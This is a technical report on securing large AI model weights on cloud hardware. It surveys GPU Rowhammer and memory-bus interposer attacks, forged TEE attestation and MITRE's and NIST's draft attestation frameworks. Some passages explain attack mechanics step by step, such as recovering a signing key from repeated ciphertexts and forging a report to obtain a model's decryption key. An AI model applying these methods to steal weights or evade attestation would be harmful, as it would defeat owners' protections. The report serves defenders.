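The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates the result by saying that the attack beat ECC on four kinds of card. The team flipped bits on all four but tested ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented out the other three gave customers no way to turn it on.

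The team found no flips on the GPUs it tested with HBM, the type of memory in the H100 and the B200, so nobody has shown that the 140 GB model is at risk on the servers most likely to run it. This is only moderately reassuring, because better attack methods alone raised the number of flips on one model of card 7,000-fold in about a year. A failed attempt on HBM may therefore be due more to the method than to the memory. HBM chips can also correct single errors internally, which may hide flips from researchers. Lin and colleagues warn that the ECC on NVIDIA's server GPUs has the same weakness with triple errors, if somebody finds a way to cause them.

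NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, it now recommends using ECC with the IOMMU, watching for unusual memory errors, and reviewing how tenants share GPUs. NVIDIA also suggests using data-centre products where security matters more. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. The Toronto group plans to release its attack code on 15 November, so operators of the affected cards have a few weeks to act.

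### What the defences stop and what they cost

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Single flips; it also detects double flips | Triple flips, forced resets, leftover data | About 6% of memory and 3 to 10% of speed on an A6000 |
| Hardware partitions | Flips in another tenant's memory, in theory | Side channels | Idle capacity in partly used partitions |
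| Repeated checks of weights | Lasting damage to weights | Theft, altered programs, errors between checks | Reading the whole model at each check |
| A whole accelerator for each tenant | Attacks by another tenant on the same chip | Takeover of the host; leftover data unless the GPU wipes its memory | Idle capacity on the whole chip |

**Error-correcting memory (ECC)** adds the least overhead of these defenses on a card that already supports it. On the 48 GB A6000, the check bits take up about 3 GB. GPUThor shows that ECC is not enough. Operators should still turn it on, because without it an attacker has more than 100,000 usable bit flips per gigabyte.

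A better solution needs new memory hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes that can repair several errors at once, or memory that counts how often a program uses each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that one method of this kind, Refresh Management, is already part of the GDDR6 standard, so a buyer can ask whether a card's memory and its controller both use it.

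**Hardware partitions** divide one GPU into several smaller ones. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), gives each tenant separate memory channels. Rowhammer affects only nearby rows, so an attacker in one partition should not be able to flip bits in another. Lin and colleagues made this argument in the GPUHammer paper but did not test it, and they left MIG out of GPUBreach. A test should include page tables, because an attacker might corrupt one inside their own partition. MIG would then keep tenants isolated only if the hardware checks the translated address against the partition's limits.

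MIG is also mostly available on server GPUs with HBM, where nobody has yet demonstrated Rowhammer. The workstation cards that most need the protection generally lack MIG. Partitioning also doesn't help with the 140 GB model on H100s, because the model is larger than the memory of a whole GPU.

Separate memory does not rule out side channels such as timing. Partitions of one chip still share some parts, such as its power supply and its connection to the host. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which side channels on GPUs leaked model parameters and images, though their summary does not say whether any of these attacks crossed a partition. Their own attacks add two recent examples from GPUs without partitions:

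- In GPUBreach, the attacker timed their own memory requests to work out when the GPU had created a new page table.
- In GPUThor, the attacker read the GPU's count of corrected errors, which is open to every user, to learn when a bit had flipped.

The second channel is easy to close by letting only administrators read the counter. Administrators need access because a sudden rise in corrected errors is one of the few warnings of an attack. The open readings of ETSI's hardware monitor could create the same problem. The timing channel is harder to close because programs have many legitimate reasons to measure time.

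**Repeated checks of weights**, which researchers have proposed, compare the model in memory with checksums calculated when it was loaded. A Blackwell GPU needs at least 17.5 milliseconds to read all 140 GB of weights, so one check a minute would use about 0.03 per cent of its memory bandwidth if it can calculate checksums as fast as it reads. But a damaged model could then give wrong answers for up to a minute. Checking before every token would roughly halve the speed for a single user.

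Checks of the weights would also have missed GPUBreach's change to the mathematics library. They would need to cover the GPU's program code too, and the reference checksums would have to be stored where the attacker could not reach them. Slalom checks the results of the GPU's multiplications from inside the CPU's TEE, so it would catch damage to either the weights or the code.

**Giving each tenant a whole accelerator** is the strongest protection against other tenants, and NVIDIA's confidential modes already do this. A model that fills the chip needs a whole accelerator anyway, but a tenant with a 10 GB model on an 80 GB GPU leaves most of the memory unused. The Next Web points out that many smaller cloud companies make their money by selling shared GPU time, so they have little reason to offer dedicated accelerators.

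Renting out whole GPUs does not protect the host from the tenant. Lin and colleagues used GPUThor to take over the host on a card with a single tenant. The hostile program could also be hidden in a software package that an honest customer downloads. The provider therefore still has to keep ECC and the IOMMU on, and wipe every memory on the chip before the next customer arrives.

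## Physical access to memory: how attestation was forged

The attacks on shared GPUs needed only a rented account. An attacker who can also open the server can tamper with its ordinary memory, and in autumn 2025 researchers published three cheap ways to do it: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. With TEE.fail, they stole a key used to authenticate the attestation reports of Intel's current TEEs. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected computer appear protected, and a model's owner may then send that computer the key that decrypts the weights.

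### Three attacks on the memory bus

Server memory comes in modules that plug into slots on the motherboard, and the wires between the slots and the CPU form the memory bus. All three attacks place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. The attacker also controls the host's software, as confidential computing's threat model already assumes.

According to Intel, WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records the encrypted data on the bus, while Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory addresses. The WireTap researchers later extended their method to the newer DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). All three attacks broke SGX, Intel's older TEE, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

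| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Processors | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation (SGX); AMD (SEV-SNP) | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation (SGX) | Intel Xeon, 5th generation (SGX and TDX); AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) |
| Cost of equipment | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Limited access to the motherboard, and control of the host | Physical access, and control of the host | Physical access, and control of the host |
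| Result | Read and write access to SGX memory; SEV-SNP protection bypassed | An SGX attestation key | An Intel key that vouches for SGX and TDX reports; a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |

The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven. Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the price of WireTap and reports that extracting the key took about 45 minutes. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the 4th and 5th Xeon generations and Xeon 6, more processors than the researchers' own summary lists.

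These prices matter because some companies that rely on TEEs had dismissed such attacks as laboratory work. An earlier memory-bus attack, described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, needed equipment that Chuang and colleagues price at about $170,000. They used second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same. The weakest class of attacker that RAND defines could now afford the parts, but would still need the skill and a way into the building.

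### Why the encryption gives secrets away

The first version of SGX, on personal computers, encrypted memory more strongly than today's servers do. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel gave up some of the encryption's guarantees to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

Strong memory encryption typically keeps a counter for each small block of data. Every write increases the counter, which is an input to the encryption, so the same data looks different each time it is written. A tag lets the CPU detect any change to the block. But the counters are also stored in memory, where an attacker could restore old ones along with the old data. The CPU therefore protects them with further counters, arranged in a tree whose top stays inside the chip.

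As memory grows, the tree takes up more space and reads can take longer to verify. Suppose a block has 64 bytes, its counter and tag take 8 bytes each, and each node of the tree holds eight counters. For 512 MB, the tree has eight levels. For 1 TB, it has 12 levels and covers about 17 billion blocks, and the counters and tags take up roughly 250 GB. In the worst case, the CPU has to check every level to verify a single read.

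Server processors leave out the counters. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that they use methods such as AES-XTS, which depend only on the key, the data and the address. In simplified form, the encrypted data *C* are

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *P* is a 16-byte piece of data, *E* is encryption with a secret key, *T* is a secret value calculated from the address, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. Nothing in this formula changes over time, which has two consequences:

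- **Repetition is visible.** The same data at the same address always produce the same *C*. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still see that a value has come back.
- **Old data remain valid.** If an attacker puts an earlier *C* back at its address, it decrypts without an error to the earlier data.

WireTap and TEE.fail use repetition to read secrets. If only a few values are possible, an observer can build a dictionary that matches each encrypted value to the original. This would not work directly on a model's weights, because a 16-byte piece holds eight 16-bit weights, which have too many possible combinations to list. A whole cryptographic key is just as unpredictable, but programs process keys in small parts that each have only a few possible values.

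To sign an attestation report, for example, a program picks a random one-time number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it copies an entry from a small table. If a group has five bits, the table has 32 entries. The observer records the encrypted form of every entry as the program fills the table, then recognises which one the program copies, and so learns five bits of *k*. After the last group, the observer knows all of *k*. The signature satisfies

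*s* = (*h* + *r* · *d*) / *k* mod *n*,

where *d* is the private key and everything else except *k* is public. Knowing *k* therefore gives *d*. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature.

Programmers already write such code to take the same time whatever the key, but this does not hide repeated values in memory. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a signing key from a virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5. Zen 5 has a feature to stop the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the encrypted data off the memory wires.

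Battering RAM uses the second consequence. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can copy encrypted data through one address and later restore it through the other. The KU Leuven team did something similar in 2024 with BadRAM, which used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with firmware defences. Battering RAM gets past those defences by creating the double address while the machine is running, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes how an attacker on SEV-SNP can replay the record of what a virtual machine loaded at launch. This lets a modified machine pass for the original.

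### From one stolen key to a model's weights

Attestation reports for TDX and SGX depend on the same Intel program, which holds a certification key for the machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a server that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date, so a policy that accepts only patched machines would not have excluded it. They then used the key to sign reports for computers with no TEE protection.

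Applied to the 140 GB model, the attack would work like this:

1. The attacker steals the certification key from one genuine Intel server, which may be in their own home.
2. On an ordinary computer, they write a TDX report with the measurements of the approved loader and a public key of their own, and sign it.
3. They obtain a valid report from a protected NVIDIA GPU in some other computer.
4. They send both reports to the key broker, whose release policy finds nothing wrong.
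5. The broker encrypts the model's key for the attacker's public key. If the attacker has a copy of the encrypted model file, they can now open it.

The attacker never has to touch the server that normally runs the model, so guarding that server is not enough if the broker accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor. A forged report also exposes prompts, because the user's software encrypts them with the public key in the report.

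In their work on TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues report that they passed NVIDIA's checks by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own. They did this while running two applications without protection, one of them a front end for a language model. Both applications used dstack, a software kit from Phala Network. Press coverage made the NVIDIA result sound broader than it was. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that TEE.fail defeats the protections of all three chipmakers, including NVIDIA.

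The GPU report was genuine, and the attacker lied only about which computer the GPU belonged to. The researchers' summary does not claim that they extracted an NVIDIA key, forged a GPU's signature or read a GPU's memory. An interposer in a memory slot could not reach the H100's high-bandwidth memory, which is inside the GPU's package.

The linked check that CENSUS built for Google Cloud would not catch this forgery, because it depends on the CPU measurements that the attacker forges. A design such as Ascend-CC should resist this attack better, since the owner encrypts the weights for the accelerator and does not rely on the CPU's report. TEE.fail is therefore a good reason for the SL5 draft's requirement that accelerators attest without relying on the host.

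### Whether physical attacks count

Neither Intel nor AMD disputes that the TEE.fail attack works. Intel responded that such attacks remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix because AMD also considers them out of scope.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, argues that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. The customer trusts the cloud company to physically guard the running machine but does not trust the company's hypervisor. This division of trust is coherent and useful, because neither a criminal who breaks into the provider's network nor an administrator working remotely gets physical access.

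But many customers buy the technology to avoid trusting the operator. Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap in blockchain networks, where anybody can join with a machine at home as long as it passes attestation. The owner of that machine is both the physical host and a likely attacker. The owner of a valuable model may face much the same problem when renting GPUs from a small company that keeps them in an unguarded building.

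The vendors' division is also harder to maintain than it looks. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, customers need not trust technicians who can touch only machines that are not running. But someone can fit an interposer while the server is off and use it after the server starts. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to gain physical access, including tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government.

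Hardware vendors may reasonably exclude physical attacks from what their products promise, but a cloud provider that leaves this exclusion out of its own promise overstates the protection. The hardware doesn't support the claim "Nobody at the cloud company can read your weights", because that claim covers the technician who replaces failed memory modules. An accurate claim would make an exception for staff with physical access, and a buyer who considers those staff a threat needs further protection.

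### New attacks in 2026

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, removed several practical obstacles. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and they were easier to notice because they were bulky and slowed the memory down. DDRop runs at full speed, costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. After one visit to install it, the attacker does the rest in software.

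DDRop makes chosen writes to memory disappear. The CPU later reads the old data, which decrypt normally, and has no means of telling that they are out of date. On Intel TDX, the team used this to gain control over the tables that assign memory to virtual machines, and demonstrated two attacks:

- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50 per cent chance of success per attempt. The hypervisor could then read its memory in plain form, while its attestation status stayed the same. On a server for the 140 GB model, that memory would hold the model's key and, during loading, the weights.
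- They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its recorded measurements with those of a trusted one. The processor then signed a false report with its genuine key.

The second attack also works in TDX's stronger mode, which adds cryptographic integrity checks. Intel had said that such checks can add protection against attacks like Battering RAM. They stop the first attack, but integrity checks alone can't prove that data are recent. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Both companies accepted the findings and again placed the attack outside their threat models.

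Two other attacks of 2026 forged AMD's attestation without physical access. The first, Fabricked, uses the motherboard's firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted. The attacker misroutes the security processor's first writes, so the processor never sets up the table that protects each customer's memory (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The system still reports success. The ETH Zurich team that developed the attack says it worked every time. AMD's advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, lists firmware updates.

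*Mior* (2026) describes the second attack, published in September, which again interferes with the routing inside the processor, this time by sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The device lets the start-up checks pass while the real protections remain unset.

Fabricked and DDRop both forge attestation reports by causing writes to memory to be dropped. AMD treated Fabricked as a vulnerability to fix because the attacker needs only software, while DDRop falls outside its threat model because the attacker needs a circuit board. This distinction makes no difference to someone whose weights are stolen, but it matters to engineers. New firmware can correct a routing error, but it cannot add missing counters to a memory encryption circuit.

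### Four candidate requirements and their costs

Operators who want to resist these attacks can ask for better hardware, better-guarded buildings or evidence of where a machine is.

| Requirement | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption with freshness and integrity checks | Recognising repeated data; restoring old data | The pattern of addresses on the bus | New hardware, less usable memory, slower access |
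| Tamper detection around the CPU and its memory | Fitting an interposer unnoticed | Devices fitted before the server is sealed | Special enclosures and slower repairs |
| Guarded sites | Outsiders | The operator's own staff; government orders | Guards, inspections and a smaller choice of providers |
| Proof of location | False reports from machines outside approved sites | Attacks inside those sites | A second root of trust, and trust in the provider |

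**Better memory encryption** removes the cause of the forged attestation. It should be a requirement wherever the machine's owner is a plausible attacker, but nobody can add it to existing servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the encryption circuit.

One alternative to a large counter tree is to protect the connection between the CPU and the memory. In *SecDDR* (2022), the memory modules have their own keys and cryptographic circuits. The CPU and the modules agree on a new shared key each time the server starts, and encrypt the tags that pass between them. Writes become slower than reads. Each module also needs a certificate, and the customer has to trust the modules' makers. These drawbacks may be acceptable, but the design turns a cheap, interchangeable part into a security device.

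Neither approach hides which addresses the CPU uses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an attack that used those addresses without needing to recognise encrypted data. Its complete remedy, a constant flow of traffic on the bus, would waste much of the memory's bandwidth. Buyers should probably accept this leak except at the highest security levels.

Tamper detection has to cover the memory slots as well as the processor. AMD has announced chips with a second layer of silicon that senses physical attacks and stops the chip from starting. The chips are for specialised uses such as defence and networking, not server CPUs, and TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples are due only in the second half of 2027. AMD warns that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. The sensors protect the silicon, so they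 might not detect an extra board in a memory slot. A server would need a tamper switch or a sealed enclosure covering both the processor and the memory, and it would have to be inspected again whenever a memory module was changed.

**Guarded sites** are the only one of the four that large cloud companies already have. *TEE Anchor* points out that data centres with tight security resist these attacks better, because an attacker who can't reach the machine can't fit an interposer. But the customer then has to trust the operator again, at least for physical security, and has no evidence that a given report came from a guarded machine.

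**Proof of location** supplies some of that evidence. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines the CPU's attestation with evidence from the server's TPM chip. The CPU maker vouches for the TEE, and the cloud company for the server. The verifier checks that both sets of measurements agree and come from the same physical machine. An attacker who steals an Intel key from a server at home fails this check because they have no TPM that the cloud company recognises.

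*Proof of Cloud* describes an implementation of the system on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and reports practical overheads. It also proves mathematically that the method works when the host's software is malicious. The method still depends on the building being secure, because an approved server would still have the right TPM and location after a technician installed DDRop in it.

The protocol behind ordinary attested connections establishes which software is running, but not where it is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker can divert such a connection to a compromised machine. The client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the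 connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing service for WhatsApp and a product from Edgeless Systems.

A stricter option is to list individual processors in secure places and give keys only to those. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or location checks. Apple's ledger of the machines in its Private Cloud Compute fleet could serve the same purpose. The operator has to update the list whenever it replaces a processor and remove any machine whose key may have leaked.

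For the 140 GB model, the list should pair each CPU with the GPUs in the same server. An attacker with an Intel CPU's stolen key would then need a report from a GPU paired with that CPU, and could no longer use one from a genuine H100 in any other computer.

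## MITRE's 2026 framework: checking a machine after it has started

TEE.fail and DDRop produced attestation reports that were false from the start. A true report can also mislead, because it describes the machine at one moment, usually start-up. Later, an intruder might alter the operating system, the operator might move the work to another server, or researchers might publish a flaw in the firmware. The report's signature would remain valid, so a model owner relying on it would not learn of these events.

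*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes how to repeat the check for as long as the machine runs. MITRE released the draft, version 0.9.6, for public review on 16 July 2026, together with the University of Kansas and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, which both sell products of the kind the framework calls for. Comments were due by 31 August, according to the draft's web page, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* (MITRE, 2026). As of early October, MITRE does not appear to have published the comments or a later version.

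### Three layers of evidence

The first layer of evidence covers the platform, specifically whether the machine has a genuine TEE with acceptable firmware. The second covers the software the machine loaded, including the model. The third covers whether the kernel (the core of the operating system) is still intact and the programs are behaving as expected after the software has loaded.

Software inside the TEE collects the evidence. An appraiser, in or next to the TEE, compares it with approved values, and a publisher sends the result to the customer's own system, which decides what to do. Exporting the raw evidence would expose memory contents to outsiders, and it would be impractical because a kernel check may read gigabytes of memory.

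Operators choose how many layers to use. The "Hardware" profile has only the first, "Workload" has the first two, and "Full" has all three. Only the Full profile monitors the running software, so a buyer who wants continuous checks has to specify it.

### Twenty threats

MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) lists 20 threats, four of which concern only industrial control systems.

| Group | Threats | Main defences |
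|---|---|---|
| Platform | Malicious firmware; side channels; a return to old firmware; implants in industrial gateways | Start-up measurements; a minimum firmware version |
| Loaded software | Poisoned downloads; an insider's altered operating system; a program swapped after measurement; unauthorised industrial control software | Signatures; approved values that the customer's staff cannot override |
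| Running software | Kernel tampering; hijacked programs; data sent to outsiders; altered industrial commands | Repeated kernel checks; monitoring of programs and connections |
| Host and credentials | Corrupted network or disk data; stolen service credentials | Encrypted traffic; short-lived credentials |
| Reporting | A dishonest publisher; replayed reports; relayed connections; misuse of remote access to industrial systems | Counters, random numbers, time limits, and attestation tied to the connection |
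| Verification services | A service that approves bad evidence; a service that withholds results | The customer's choice of verifier; time limits |

The annex is supposed to explain why each threat matters and why its defence should work, but most entries only describe the attack in one sentence and name a defence. MITRE acknowledges that it has done no formal threat assessment and leaves testing of the defences to future work.

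The annex also assumes that nobody has physical access to the chip or a stolen signing key. An attacker who extracted a key using TEE.fail could run a fake appraiser that reports the machine as healthy every minute, so repeating the check would not expose the fraud.

### Three threats traced to their remaining risks

**Kernel tampering.** Suppose an intruder breaks into the virtual machine that serves the 140 GB model and installs a rootkit, malicious software that hides in the kernel. The rootkit can read the model's key and copy the weights. The start-up report stays the same because the machine did load the approved kernel.

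The kernel in memory must therefore match its approved state at every check. The evidence-collecting software hashes two tables that the kernel uses to find its own functions. It also lists the loaded kernel modules. The appraiser compares the results with approved values. MITRE also suggests a deeper check of kernel memory and names Invary's product as an example.

Linux has legitimate ways to attach extra code to kernel functions without changing either table. Spina and colleagues concede that the basic checks miss such code. Products must either check for it or disclose that they don't.

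Another weakness is where the appraiser can run. Rogers (2026), in *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era*, points out that a compromised kernel can misreport its own state. Yet the framework allows the appraiser to run in a container beside the workload, and containers normally share a kernel. It also allows the appraiser to run at a higher privilege level that the workload's kernel can't reach. The higher level should be mandatory wherever the appraiser has to assess that kernel.

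An administrator could restart the server with an older, properly signed firmware version that has a known flaw, and secure boot would accept it. The requirement is therefore proof that the firmware is no older than a stated minimum. The processor's signed report includes the firmware version, and the appraiser rejects any version below the minimum. Each request contains a new random number, so a report from before the restart can't be reused. The remaining risk is a flaw that nobody has found or fixed yet.

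An intruder who controls the publisher could resend an old passing result or hide a failure. To let the customer recognise old results, each result has a number that always increases, and the customer's system rejects any number it has already seen. If no result arrives within a set time, the system must treat this as a failure and stop trusting the machine. A restart resets the numbering, so the machine then has to pass a complete new check.

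Spina and colleagues argue that the publisher cannot forge evidence because it lacks the TEE's keys. But the publisher signs the message that states whether the machine passed, and the framework's overview of keys lists none for the appraiser. Unless the appraiser also signs its verdict, a compromised publisher may be able to change a fail to a pass. The framework's public log of results would help only if the publisher cannot add false entries to it.

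### How long a compromise can last

Spina and colleagues recommend a check every 60 seconds by default. Operators can change the interval, and customers should be able to request an immediate check, for example after news of an attack.

If an operator checks a machine every 10 minutes, an intruder has at most 10 minutes before being detected, provided that the check can detect the compromise. The average is 5 minutes if the break-in is equally likely at any moment between checks.

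An intruder who blocks the reports has more time, because the framework recommends waiting twice the normal interval before treating silence as a failure. With reports due every 10 minutes, the customer waits until 20 minutes after the last one, so an intruder who breaks in *u* minutes after that report has 20 − *u* minutes.

Credentials can last even longer. The framework recommends that they expire within two or three check intervals, which is at most 30 minutes in this example. If the compromised machine renews a 30-minute credential just before it fails the check at minute 10, the credential stays valid until about minute 40 unless someone revokes it.

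| Situation | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The next check detects the intruder | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The intruder blocks all reports | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| A credential stays valid until it expires | Depends on when the machine renews it | 40 minutes |

With a check every 60 seconds, all these times are a tenth as long. They leave out the time needed to appraise the evidence and act on the result.

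Whether 5 minutes is acceptable depends on how fast data can be copied out. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying the 140 GB model takes 112 seconds. An intruder who starts immediately would finish before the next 10-minute check about 81 per cent of the time. With a check every 60 seconds, the intruder could take at most 75 GB. If outgoing data were limited to 1 MB per second, the intruder could take only 0.6 GB in 10 minutes, so frequent checks work best together with such a limit. Neither measure protects the model's key, which is small enough to be copied out almost instantly.

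An intruder can also tamper with the kernel and repair it before the next check. If the change lasts one minute and happens at a random time, a check every 10 minutes has a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. An intruder who knows the schedule can reduce that chance to zero. Checking at random times would restore the 10 per cent chance, but the framework does not specify this. Logs of new programs and network connections are less vulnerable because they record events between checks.

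### Who may check the evidence

Somebody has to confirm that a real chip signed the platform evidence. The framework distinguishes three arrangements:

- The customer checks the signature directly against the chip maker's certificates.
- The cloud company runs a service that does part of the checking.
- The chip maker runs an online service that issues the result.

Each customer declares which of these it accepts. The suggested default for end users is to accept only the first, because they did not choose the cloud company. An operator who already trusts its cloud company can accept all three. MITRE's *Annex B Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) is meant to help cloud companies determine which customers could accept their services.

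A customer who checks a machine directly avoids the risk that a hacked or coerced service could approve a bad one, but must then do the checking correctly.

The attestation report also has to include the key for the end user's encrypted connection, but many services decrypt traffic at a load balancer before it reaches the TEE, so the user sees the load balancer's key instead. Spina and colleagues write that this problem affects most real deployments. They recommend either a load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it or a second layer of encryption that ends inside the TEE.

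### After a failed check

If any active layer fails its check, the whole machine fails. Unusual program behaviour can instead raise an alert, which keeps the machine in service while the operator investigates or refines the rules.

If a machine fails a check, the key store stops releasing keys to it and the customer's system can block its traffic. The framework recommends replacing the machine rather than repairing it, and the replacement must pass every check before it receives any keys.

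Spina and colleagues write that revoking the keys makes the workload "effectively" inert. That is true of a program that needs a key for every file it opens, but a model server needs its key only once, when it loads the weights. After revocation, the 140 GB would still be readable in the accelerator's memory, and an intruder may have a copy of the key. The operator therefore also has to cut the network connection, stop the virtual machine and wipe the accelerator. If the model's key may have leaked, the owner should re-encrypt the stored model with a new one, though this doesn't protect copies the thief already has.

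With automatic shutdown, a false alarm takes a healthy server offline. At one check a minute, 100 servers go through 144,000 checks a day. If one check in 100,000 fails by mistake, this happens about ten times a week. Operators will probably set behaviour monitoring to only raise alerts for some time, and during that period it will not stop attackers.

### Withdrawing trust in firmware or a chip

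When researchers find a flaw in firmware, the operator can raise the minimum version. Every machine below the minimum then fails its next platform check. An alert is not an option for platform failures, so raising the minimum on the day a fix comes out could shut down the whole fleet. Waiting until every server has the update avoids this but leaves vulnerable machines trusted in the meantime. An operator could update and re-approve servers in groups, starting with those that hold the most valuable models. The framework sets no deadline for raising the minimum.

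Continuous checks only partly cover the "patch gap", the weeks in which attackers already exploit a flaw but the operator has not installed a fix. The checks may catch a rootkit that an intruder installs through the flaw, but MITRE concedes that they miss attacks that change only a program's data, such as the setting that marks a user as an administrator. Rogers, Invary's chief executive, argues that the checks do cover the gap. Rogers's article seems to be the only substantial published commentary on the framework, and Invary is one of the companies behind the framework.

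Some flaws, such as the one behind TEE.fail, have no firmware fix, so requiring a minimum firmware version does not exclude vulnerable machines. The customer has to reject the affected processor model entirely or accept only listed machines. The framework's platform requirements do not include a list of withdrawn chips or a check for revoked certificates, and both should be mandatory.

### NIST's single check

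In NIST's draft IR 8320E, Bartock and colleagues take a simpler approach for cloud workloads, in which the machine must pass attestation before it receives the model's key. They suggest that the policy for releasing the key require an approved version of the model, current firmware and verified hardware. The draft sets no interval for repeating the check. NIST took comments until 13 July and does not appear to have published them.

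| | NIST's draft | MITRE's draft |
|---|---|---|
| When to check | Before key release | Before key release and while the machine runs |
| What to check | The TEE and the software at start-up | The same, plus the running kernel and programs |
| Who appraises | Intel's online service, in the prototype | An appraiser in or next to the TEE |
| After a failure | The machine receives no key | Keys and credentials are withdrawn and the machine is replaced |
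| Evidence that it works | A prototype on Microsoft's cloud | None yet; MITRE plans open-source software |

NIST's prototype runs a small model that predicts diabetes risk from eight measurements, and deletes the decrypted model afterwards. A program that restarts for each job and requests the key each time would repeat the attestation without any monitoring software. This could work well for short jobs, but it would be far too slow for the 140 GB model, which can take 14 seconds to load.

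The sample release policy is weaker than the text describes. Bartock and colleagues write that it requires current firmware, but the printed policy sets that requirement to "false". It also does not specify which software the machine must run. As printed, the policy would accept any virtual machine with Intel TDX, including an attacker's own. An operator who copies the example should turn on the firmware check and add the measurements of the approved software.

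MITRE's approach suits long-running servers better than NIST's single check, but it adds privileged monitoring software that could itself have flaws. NIST's check is easier to build and audit. For a valuable model, an operator should get the release policy right first and then add MITRE's continuous checks.

### How far the drafts cover accelerators

NIST's prototype runs entirely on a CPU, and the draft has no requirements for accelerators. MITRE's main document includes a section on GPUs, but that section is only guidance. The document lists compromised GPU firmware as a threat, but Annex C does not include it.

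The guidance calls for a signed report from each GPU and a minimum version for its firmware and driver. If one GPU fails the check, the whole server fails. At one check a minute, a server with eight GPUs produces 11,520 reports a day. Spina and colleagues leave operators to work out whether their systems can handle that load.

The appraiser derives the random numbers for the CPU and GPU reports from the same inputs. This prevents an attacker from reusing an old GPU report, but the attacker can still pair a forged CPU report with a fresh report from a genuine GPU elsewhere, as in TEE.fail.

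Under the guidance, the GPU should also confirm that memory encryption is on. The H100 apparently does not encrypt its memory, so an appraiser that applied this check literally would have to reject every H100.

The continuous checks barely cover the accelerator. The framework verifies the weights when the machine decrypts them, because hashing a file of more than 100 GB at start-up would take too long. Afterwards, it monitors the kernel and programs on the CPU side, so it would miss an attack like GPUHammer that flips a bit in GPU memory.

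Spina and colleagues want GPU makers to agree on standard readings of memory access and computing activity, which might reveal some of these attacks. They also plan to make the GPU guidance mandatory and to add rules for training across several machines. Neither the draft nor ETSI's 2026 specification requires protection for the links between GPUs.
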